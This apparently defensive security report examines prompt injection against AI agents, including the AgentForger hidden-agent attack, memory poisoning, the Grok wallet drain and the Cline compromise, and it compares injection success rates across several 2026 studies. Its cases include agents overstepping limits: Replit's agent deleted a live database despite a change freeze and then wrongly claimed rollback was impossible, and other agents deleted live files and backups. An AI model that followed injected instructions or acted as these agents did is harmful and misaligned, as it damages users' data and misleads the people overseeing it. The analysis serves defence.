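2. Ordinary code looks up the contact details that were on the account before the conversation began and sends a recovery code to one of them. The code expires after a short time.

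3. The person enters the recovery code on a separate page. Software compares it with the one it sent, limits the number of guesses, and allows a new password only if they match. The model never sees the code and can't approve the reset.

4. If the account has two-factor authentication, the software asks for more proof. NIST's options include two recovery codes obtained in different ways, or one code together with a login method that the user still has.

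5. The software tells the owner about the recovery through the contact details already on file. NIST requires a notification. A service could also delay changes to those contact details for a few days, so that the owner has time to object.

If a thief had tried the Instagram attack on this system, the model might have accepted the thief's claims, but the recovery it started would have sent the code to the real owner. The thief could still annoy people with unwanted codes or try to trick them into revealing one, so the service would need to limit how often anyone can start a recovery for the same account.

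Meta's planned fix, which checks the email address before any reset begins, is similar to the second step. It would stop the attack described in Meta's letter, but it wouldn't help users who have lost access to the email address on their account, which may be why they turned to the assistant.

Those people need a slower process, separate from the chat. A bank could check the customer's identity documents again. Many Instagram users never showed documents when they joined, so Meta has no earlier record to compare new documents with. A passport in the name of Jane Smith doesn't prove that she owns an account called "sunset". Comparing a video of the person with the pictures on the account is also a weak check, if Malwarebytes is right about the fake videos.

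A recovery code or trusted contact set up in advance would work better, but most people don't think about account recovery until they need it. Under strict rules, some honest owners would lose their accounts for good. To avoid this, a social network might accept a small risk of theft, perhaps by allowing a reset after a long wait and several warnings to the old contact addresses. The network should make that choice deliberately and write it into the software, instead of leaving a model to decide during a sympathetic conversation.

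Two-factor authentication limited the damage at Meta because the reset tool apparently couldn't switch it off. An agent that can reset both the password and the second factor removes this protection. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset both. A company should therefore not give one agent both permissions, so that fooling it isn't enough to get into a protected account.

### When the account belongs to an employee

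A stolen employee account can open the company's email, files and internal software, especially where one login works for everything. The intruder also gets whatever the employee's AI assistants can reach, without needing prompt injection. At Clorox, according to the complaint, one phone call led to a second account in IT security and then to an attack that disrupted the whole business.

The takeover of an administrator's account is even more dangerous because the attacker can often reset other people's passwords without the helpdesk agent. Resetting the administrator's password again won't remove any new accounts the attacker has created or reverse any changes to the security settings.

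Employers have some advantages over Instagram in verifying who is requesting a reset. They know who their employees are, usually have a phone number collected at hiring, and can ask a manager to confirm the request in person or on a call the manager makes. A new employee's name and job title are often on LinkedIn, so knowing them proves very little.

Employers also handle far fewer resets than a social network, so they can spend more time on each one. For ordinary staff, an agent could start the kind of recovery described above and leave verification to the company's login system. Salesforce now asks a person to confirm before Agentforce resets a password, but this helps only if that person can check who is asking. An employee who approves a request just because it looks plausible makes the same mistake that Clorox attributes to Cognizant's help desk.

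The agent should have no permission to reset administrators' credentials. It can open a ticket and tell the person whom to call. Two members of the security team can then verify the administrator's identity and approve the reset from their own accounts. This takes longer but should rarely be necessary.

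## Agents with write or delete access: Amazon Q Developer and ChatGPT Workspace Agents

A password reset is a write action that changes only one part of an account record. Many companies give agents much wider write access, to databases, code, mailboxes and calendars, so that the agents can finish a job instead of telling an employee how to do it.

### What write access adds

An attacker who gets an agent to change one record could cost a company more than one who gets it to delete them all. Suppose an agent manages a company's supplier records. Staff would notice if the records were deleted the next time they tried to pay someone, but if the agent changed one supplier's bank account number to the attacker's, the company might pay the attacker for months before the supplier complained.

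Write access also includes actions that people don't usually think of as changing data. An agent that can send messages can send an attacker's message in an employee's name, and colleagues will trust it more than a stranger's email. An agent that can edit sharing settings can share a private folder with an outside account, and the attacker can then read the files without using the agent again.

Some agents can also save notes for themselves or schedule future tasks. An attacker can use these features to leave instructions that the agent follows on later runs, even after the original email or web page is gone.

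### What the agent's key allows

An agent needs credentials to use other software. Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it has permission. Others use a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Outlook or Slack that an employee authorises once. Either way, the service checks the credential deterministically before carrying out a request.

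The table shows what an attacker could do through an imaginary shop's agent if the agent held each of three access keys. The agent answers questions about deliveries, and the shop's database has separate tables for customers, orders and delivery notes.

| Key | What the attacker could do | What the database would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only key for the whole database | Read every customer's address and orders | Any change or deletion |
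| Key to read and write delivery notes | Read, falsify or erase the notes | Any access to customers or orders |
| Administrator key | Read, change or delete everything, and create new keys | Nothing |

An agent with the read-only key could leak the whole customer list, while the key for delivery notes puts only one table at risk, so the read-only key isn't necessarily the safest. An agent that has to look up orders and edit notes could have permission to read one table and write to the other. The administrator key is convenient because the agent is never blocked by missing permissions. The agent in the Supabase ticket attack had a role with similar access.

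### The Amazon Q Developer extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Programmers can add it to the code editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025, an outsider inserted a destructive instruction for the assistant into version 1.84.0 of the extension, and AWS released that version to the public.

The outsider first exploited an ordinary weakness in how AWS built its software. The extension's code was in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can propose changes. AWS's CodeBuild service can automatically build and test these changes, which means running a stranger's code. AWS (2025) explained in a bulletin that this code could search the build machine's memory and copy the token that CodeBuild used to access the repository. The outsider obtained AWS's token this way.

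According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used the token, which had more permissions than it should have, to add malicious code to the repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS then replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. Installed copies of 1.84.0 still contained the code, so AWS told users to update.

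AWS didn't disclose how many people had installed the altered version. In its first announcement, preserved in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS mentioned only an "attempted" modification and said the issue hadn't affected end-users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that the released extension had contained the malicious code.

INCIBE's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), explains that the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error (a mistake in how it was written) stopped it from calling Amazon Q's command-line tool. That tool would have received the instruction. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, also concludes that the code ran on users' machines and then failed because of a typo. AWS simplifies slightly when it says the code did no damage because the error kept it from executing.

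These accounts agree that the instruction never reached the assistant. Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 could check for the error, so the claim of no damage doesn't depend entirely on trusting AWS. But AWS was lucky, because none of its safeguards stopped the release. The catalogue's severity score of 5.1 out of 10 (medium) is for code that didn't work, and a working version would presumably have scored much higher.

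It is less clear how far the attacker's access extended. AWS said the attacker had also extracted the token for one other repository, that of the AWS SDK for .NET, a set of programming tools. Michael Bargury of Zenity found, on his blog mbgsec (2025), that the stolen token also gave write access to other AWS programming extensions. He told the news site The Stack, for *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, that the weakness had affected more than the two repositories AWS mentioned, and that the proposals used to steal the token were still missing from the public evidence. None of this shows that the attacker altered anything else.

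Prompt injection played only a small part in this attack. The attacker didn't have to fool a model to get into the extension, and once the malicious code was running on a programmer's computer, it could have tried to delete files without the assistant. Using the assistant was convenient and perhaps less suspicious, because a security scanner may not recognise an instruction in plain English as malware. AWS advised customers to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary", and a read-only token would not have let the attacker change the extension.

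### AgentForger

Employees build ChatGPT Workspace Agents by describing in a chat what they want. The agents can work in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams, and can run on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that write data need a person's approval by default, but the employee who builds an agent can change that setting.

In June 2026, researchers at Zenity found that an attacker could build one of these agents for an employee by sending them a link. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1*, the link led to the genuine ChatGPT website and contained instructions for the agent builder. When the employee clicked it, the builder ran the instructions immediately instead of leaving them in the text box for the employee to read and send.

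The attack worked only if the employee was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook. These conditions would rule out many people, but probably few employees at a company that uses Workspace Agents heavily. Because the service was already connected, no new consent screen appeared. The demonstration used Outlook to carry the attacker's instructions.

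After the click, the builder created an agent from a template, attached the employee's existing connectors and changed the approval setting to "Never ask". It published the agent and gave it twelve hourly schedules, spaced five minutes apart. It also started the agent in preview mode, which used the employee's real accounts with approvals already off.

Every five minutes, the agent checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* reports that the researchers got the agent to map the organisation's staff and projects and to find a takeover document, a file of employees' pay and a password in Slack.

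The agent then used the employee's identity to send colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The researchers also tested a message asking for approval of a $242,500 bank transfer and a calendar invitation that included an outsider. They don't report that anyone transferred money or that the agent deleted anything. However, The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the instructions in the link also told the builder to turn off approval for deletions.

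AgentForger is a version of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a logged-in person's browser do something the person didn't intend. SearchLeak used a similar attack on Copilot, but its link produced only a single search, while AgentForger's link produced an agent that could keep following new instructions.

Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. Zenity announced the flaw publicly on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), which explains that OpenAI removed the part of the web address that could carry instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* found no evidence that criminals had discovered or used the flaw.

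That fix closed the route through the link. Zenity also identified another cause: the builder let the text describing an agent change the agent's approval settings. Zenity doesn't report a change to this part of the design. If it remains, an attacker who finds another way to get text into the builder could turn off human approval again. OpenAI could prevent this by blocking the builder from changing the setting and requiring a logged-in person to press a button instead.

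The employee might well have noticed nothing, but an administrator who looked could have found an unfamiliar agent running every five minutes. OpenAI's overview, published before Zenity's report, describes a console where administrators can see which agents exist and logs that record every change and run. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* therefore exaggerates when it calls the agent "completely invisible to the victim organization". The logs could take up to half an hour to record an event, though, and the agent could have run six times by then.

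Administrators could also have limited the damage in advance. OpenAI lets them turn off particular actions across the organisation and restrict the inputs an action accepts. If the email connector had been able to send only to addresses inside the company, the agent could not have emailed its findings to the attacker, but it could still have sent the fake login page to colleagues.

### Schedules and stored instructions

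An employee who suspects phishing usually changes their password. A new password wouldn't remove an agent like the one in AgentForger or cancel its schedules, which add up to 288 runs a day. The company would have to find and delete the agent, disconnect its services, and check whether the agent had created anything else, such as a mail-forwarding rule or a shared link.

An attacker can use an assistant's memory for the same purpose without a schedule. One version of ZombieAgent, the attack that leaked data from ChatGPT one character at a time, planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes the result as a persistent spy inside the user's account. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware, the security firm behind the research, also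 described a version that spread to other people through the victim's inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaws in December 2025.

Workspace Agents keep a separate memory for each person who uses them in ChatGPT, but one shared memory for each channel in Slack. An instruction planted in a channel's memory could therefore affect everyone who uses the agent there. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the risk would depend on what the agent will store.

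Memory makes an attack harder to investigate because an agent may act on hostile text weeks after reading it. An investigator who looks only at the conversation where the damage happened will find an innocent request. OpenAI's logs record when an agent writes to its memory, which gives the investigator a place to start.

### Two real incidents in 2026

No public report confirms that injected text made an agent delete an organisation's data in 2026. However, injected text apparently led to real changes in two incidents that year, to the contents of a wallet in one and to a piece of software in the other.

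Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet that a separate trading bot, Bankrbot, had automatically set up for its account. Bankrbot took orders from posts on X. In May, someone posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order to send tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000–200,000.

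Grok translated a message, which is harmless in most settings. The serious mistake was letting a chatbot's public reply authorise a payment. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had also sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked Bankrbot's transfer tools, so a stranger could widen the agent's permissions. Bankrbot's founder said that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered the wallet.

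The attacker's message has since disappeared, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says its reporters couldn't examine it. The Morse code details are therefore less certain than the transfer, which Bankrbot's founder acknowledged.

The altered software was Cline, an AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that a malicious report title could therefore make the agent run an attacker's code.

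Cline's developers let the agent edit problem reports but only read the program's code. However, the agent shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the process that published new versions of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub removed the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly process would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials, which the agent's own permissions didn't include.

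The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline's developers did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour. They also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which many programmers install software. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish an altered version of Cline.

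The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. Its only change was to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer without permission. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, because some computers download the same package repeatedly. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software and says that it poses no security risk. Still, it would be alarming to discover that an agent you hadn't chosen to install had full access to your computer, and an attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

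The link to prompt injection is likely but not proven. Rizwan shows how an attacker could have obtained the token through the agent, but does not publish the hostile text that extracted it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the attacker only as having "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. The flaw is the most plausible explanation because it exposed the same token that the attacker used.

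### Replit and deletion without an attacker

Agents have deleted a lot of data with no attacker involved. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The deleted data included records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the security firm Adversa AI, Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

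Lemkin asked the agent whether he could recover the data. The agent replied that a rollback (returning the database to an earlier state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version. But the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company soon introduced separate databases for development and live use.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, but the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. A prompt injection would have relied on the same permission. Separating the databases protects against both, as long as the agent has no credentials for the live one.

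Lemkin's experience wasn't unusual. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data security company Cyera collected 188 cases in which agents harmed companies without any attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, Cyera searched 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. Cyera recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. The agents nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before dangerous commands.

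These figures can't show how often agents delete things, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures companies didn't disclose. Cyera also sells products that monitor agents. But the 65 reported cases of damage from deletion, and the lack of any confirmed case of deletion through injection in 2026, suggest that accidents are currently the more common cause.

### Agents that read only trusted text

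A company could let a powerful agent read only text written by its own staff. An outsider could not then attack it through an email or ticket, and would first have to break into an employee's account or alter the software, which takes much more effort. This restriction is sensible for an agent that manages a live database.

Keeping strangers' text away from the agent doesn't reduce the damage if something goes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1 in 500 chance each year of reaching the agent and that losing the database would cost $5 million. The expected loss from attacks is $10,000 a year. If the agent also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of deleting the database by mistake, accidents add $50,000. The restriction on text lowers only the expected loss from attacks, whereas removing the agent's permission to delete the database lowers both.

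Text can also come from less trustworthy places than it seems. In the Amazon Q attack, the hostile instruction was in an official AWS release, which programmers had good reason to trust. In June 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw in the software behind the same assistant's plugins. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that a malicious project folder could run commands when a programmer opened it and accepted a prompt to trust it. Programmers often open other people's projects, and many will accept such a prompt so that they can start work.

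### When damage can be undone

Backups protect well against deletion if the agent can't reach them. In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups within seconds, according to RIAMO. CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running on Claude. If the credentials for the live database can also delete the backup, the backup offers little protection against an attack or a mistake. Backups should be in a separate account that the agent has no key to.

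A backup also lacks any changes made after it was taken. If a company copies its database every night and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, the company loses most of a day's work. Some databases also keep a continuous record of changes, which lets staff restore the data as it was a minute before the deletion.

Changes that go unnoticed are harder to reverse. If an agent altered a supplier's bank details three months ago, every recent backup contains the false number, and restoring an older one would erase three months of legitimate work. The company needs a history of each record that shows who changed what, so that staff can reverse the agent's edits and keep everyone else's. Workspace Agents have a version history, but it restores earlier versions of the agent, not the records the agent changed.

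With staged changes, an agent works on a copy, and its edits reach the live system only after a separate step. Programmers already do this when they propose a change to shared code for a colleague to review. Staging protects the live system only if the copy is separate from it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a Reddit post by a developer who had told Claude Code, a coding agent, to work on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 shortcuts to the live folders. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

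The developer had used Git, a program that records every version of a file, but the agent deleted that history too, and he had no copy on another computer. The story comes from a single post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the mechanism is believable, and an agent without write access to the live folders couldn't have made the mistake.

An undo feature can reverse everyday errors. Many services keep deleted files in a bin for several weeks, which gives the owner time to notice the deletion. The agent should not have permission to empty that bin. A company can also hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel them, but this helps only if someone is checking them.

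Other harm is outside the company's control. Cline's developers could publish a corrected version, but they couldn't remove OpenClaw from other people's computers and had to ask users to do it. Bankrbot's founder said that about 80% of the stolen funds came back and that the rest was in dispute. Blockchain transfers can't be reversed, so the recovery depended on whoever held the tokens agreeing to return them.

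## Experiments that compare injection channels

Reports of incidents and demonstrations seldom show how often an attack would work. Three 2026 studies measured success rates for attacks on AI agents while varying the source of the hostile text, such as an email, a chat message or a file. The channel often made a large difference, as did the choice of model. Some of the gaps between channels probably come from how the researchers set up their tests.

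### LivePI

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed on people's computers. OpenClaw ran on a rented server and had working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, as well as a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker had five goals: emailing out wallet files, turning off the firewall and automatic updates, running an unknown script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, and transferring cryptocurrency.

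The researchers tested five models once each on the same 169 cases. An attack counted as successful if the hostile content affected the agent's actions and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged the records, and the researchers also looked for real effects, such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Channel | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
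|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 11% | 17% | 27% | 28% | 30% |

In the group chats, the attacker mentioned the agent by name and told it what to do. The attacker's account couldn't message the agent privately, but OpenClaw's default settings let anyone in a shared group give it a task. Zhao and colleagues count this as indirect injection, but it seems closer to direct injection because the attacker was talking to the agent.

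Zhao and colleagues traced the result to OpenClaw's code, which put group messages under the user label, no matter who sent them, and emails and files under the tool label. They consider this one of the main causes, which is plausible, but their test doesn't isolate the label's effect. The group messages were plain commands, and the agent had no other task when it received them. The emails used ten techniques that were more elaborate, such as a made-up approval trail, and reached the agent while it was checking the inbox for its owner. Sending the same words under both labels would show how much the label matters.

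The operator can fix this without a better model. Chat apps identify the sender of each message, so ordinary code could reject commands from anyone except the owner.

The file was a to-do list with the hostile instruction as its last item, and the user had asked the agent to complete the items in order. GLM-5 followed the hostile instruction half the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The user had also asked the agent to follow the setup steps in the online tutorial, but four of the five models never carried out the instruction hidden there. Perhaps an order to email wallet files looks more out of place in a programming tutorial than in a list of office chores.

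In the repository attack, by contrast, the hostile instructions were program code, which ran when the agent loaded the attacker's package. The attack did not require the model to follow a written instruction, so a filter for suspicious wording would not have helped. With only four cases per model, the rates are very rough.

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 times in 169, and 15 of those failures were in group chats. Without them, its rate would fall from 11% to 2%. Each case ran only once, so small differences between models, such as one successful email in 50 versus three, aren't reliable.

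Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence that combined a filter on incoming text with fixed rules for allowing, blocking or reviewing tool calls. With this defence in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, and only nine of 899 tool calls were interrupted during ordinary work. But they had tailored the rules to these attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would handle others.

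### The same instruction in different places

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same hostile text in every location to separate the effect of the channel from that of the wording, which LivePI had mixed. They tested eight models on 30 tasks, ten each in coding, office workflows, and everyday tools for email, banking, travel and similar uses. The tests covered 24 attacker goals and 36 injection locations.

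Scripts checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. The success rates count only runs in which the agent had read the hostile text, so they don't measure how often agents came across it. The paper doesn't give the total number of runs behind its main results.

The next table shows four of the seven coding goals, with an agent running on GPT-5.4.

| Location | List all files | Write insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Delete the system's account file |
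|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Program code | 19% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 0% |

An agent is supposed to do what its user asks, so high rates for the user's prompt are not a fault in themselves. But they show why SearchLeak and AgentForger were so dangerous, since both used a link to put the attacker's words in place of the user's request.

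Across all seven goals, the agent followed instructions in the README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as those in code or data files. A README file tells people how to work with a project, so instructions are normal there. Guo and colleagues call this pattern the "trust region effect", meaning that an agent implicitly trusts some parts of its surroundings more than others. They infer this trust from the agent's behaviour and acknowledge that they didn't measure it inside the model.

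The task instructions may have strengthened the effect, because every coding task began by asking the agent to get familiar with the project and skim any documentation it found. An agent not asked to do this might give a README file less weight.

The ranking of channels also depends on the attacker's goal. A request for code that favoured some minority groups in awarding scholarships succeeded 10% of the time when placed in program code and never when placed in the README file. An instruction about how to write a function may seem more natural next to other functions.

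The office tasks used four common workplace apps: GitHub, Slack, the wiki Confluence and Jira. GPT-5.4 followed far fewer instructions here.

| Location | Spread a phishing notice | Falsely blame an engineer | Delete database records | Close a ticket and invite an outsider | Leak query results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub comment | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack message | 17% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
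| Confluence page | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jira ticket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on the database presented the deletion as routine cleanup. Ten tasks with three positions in each message would give about 30 runs per cell, so 7% probably means two successes. That is enough to show that the attack can succeed, but not that it is more dangerous through Slack than through GitHub.

A larger test ran a single office task 1,440 times and varied the order in which the agent read the apps, which made little difference. Injections succeeded 6.9% of the time in Slack and 1.4% in Jira, but the 95% confidence intervals still overlapped slightly. The ranking of office apps is therefore much less certain than the gap between a README file and program code.

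Changing the model often mattered more than changing the location of the hostile text. With the same text, the average attack success rate in coding tasks was 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% for GPT-5.4, 0.6% for GPT-5.6, and zero for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In office tasks, the rates for the two Claude models were 2.6% and 1.6%.

These low rates come from one fixed text, and a determined attacker would try others. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections that worked on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and then tried them on GPT-5.4. The injections succeeded in a third of 30 new test cases, while three standard templates failed every time. Their published example imitated a new message from the user and repeated the user's real task, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that style affects how a model represents a text's source.

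Optimised attacks don't always carry over to a stronger model. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. Guo and colleagues may have had more success because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 come from the same company, or because their attacker wrote a new text for each task.

### INFUSE

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, studied agents that type commands in a terminal to edit files, install software and contact other computers. Their benchmark covers 12 kinds of content that such an agent may read, including ordinary files, configuration files, logs, error messages and the output of commands, but it does not cover direct injection.

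The researchers tested 19 models on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and writing documentation. They paired the tasks with 56 attacks, including stealing credentials, giving an account administrator rights and installing malicious packages. Not every attack suited every task, so the tests without any defence came to 26,220 attack runs.

GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had followed the attacker's instructions. Separate scripts checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential or a stolen file. The table shows some of the 19 models and the average for all of them.

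| Model | Runs | Success according to the judge | Success according to the scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,832 | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of 19 models | | 19.6% | 15.4% |

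Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short. In a hand-checked sample, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had followed the attacker. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so this error rate doesn't apply to the whole study, but the judge probably missed a fair number of successful attacks.

GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a step required before the user's task, and completed both. It completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the requested work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

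The benchmark records which kind of content carried each attack, but Nguyen and colleagues publish success rates only by model, task, type of harm and defence. Their results therefore can't show whether an attack in an error message is more dangerous than one in a configuration file.

The experiments show that the software around the model affects whether an attack works. All the main tests used a simple program that lets the model run one command at a time. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked there and repeated them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some drop was likely even in the original program, because the researchers repeated only successful attacks, and a few of those may have succeeded by luck. Still, a success rate measured in one tool may not apply to another.

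One of the defences they tested bears on LivePI's explanation. They wrapped everything the agent read in tags naming its source and added a reminder not to follow instructions inside them. On tasks chosen because they were especially vulnerable, this reduced the average attack success rate from 58% to about 26%. Labels may therefore help more than the probes by Ye and colleagues suggest, though they don't reliably stop attacks, and the reminder could account for much of the improvement.

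### Agreements and conflicts between the studies

Agents seem to follow hostile text more often when it arrives where instructions normally belong. LivePI found this for group messages under the user label, and Guo and colleagues found it for prompts, tool descriptions and README files. Email injections were fairly weak in both studies, and email was the least effective type of location on average in Guo and colleagues' ranking of the everyday-tool tests with GPT-4o.

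Slack attacks succeeded far more often in LivePI than in Guo and colleagues' tests, but the two studies tested different attacks. In LivePI, the attacker addressed the agent in a channel and gave it a task, and every attack succeeded. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the agent came across a hostile message while working for someone else, and the success rate with GPT-5.4 never exceeded 17%. A company deciding whether to connect its agent to Slack would need to know which of these attacks the agent allows.

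The results for web pages also differ. LivePI's online tutorial failed against four of five models, while web pages were the most effective location in the tests on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's age may explain much of the difference, but the tests also used different pages and hostile texts.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't consistently safer, while Guo and colleagues found several that were almost immune to their fixed text. These findings are compatible because the first study didn't include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and in the second, GPT-5.4 could resist a standard text and still follow a better one.

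### No direct comparison of the four deployments

None of these studies compares a public chatbot, an internal assistant, a helpdesk agent and an agent with write access using the same model, permissions and attacker. LivePI and INFUSE tested agents that could change many things on a computer. The office agents in *Where You Inject Matters* had access to some of the data an internal assistant would use, but they could also change records. None of the studies tested a helpdesk agent that resets passwords.

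Kaya and colleagues' tests of website plugins cover public chatbots, but they use different models and attacks from LivePI. Comparing their 37% for tool hijacking with LivePI's 100% for group chats therefore gives very little evidence about which kind of product is easier to attack.

A fair test would give one attacker the same number of attempts against all four deployments, with the same model in each. It would need two rounds. In one, every agent would have the same tools, to isolate the effect of the channel. In the other, each would have its usual tools, because the deployments differ largely in their tools.

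Even that test would measure only how often attacks succeed. LivePI gave the same weight to a transfer of 0.0001 of a Solana coin as to turning off a server's firewall. A company choosing between two agents would also have to estimate how much harm a successful attack on each could do.

### Anthropic's tests by type of agent

Model makers also publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, browser use and computer use (operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard).

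According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the Opus 5 system card reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic ran that evaluation on its own software. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Zero in 129 is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that the model is immune. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. They also weren't a random sample, and real attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.

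The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single model's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend heavily on the type of agent. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. Against an agent using a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

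The coding result covers only the attacks in that test. In LivePI, the same model ran hostile code from a repository in two of four cases.

Safeguards outside the model also affect how often attacks succeed. In older browser tests by Anthropic, they cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A company that uses the model through other software may not have those safeguards, in which case the lower figure wouldn't apply.

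### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

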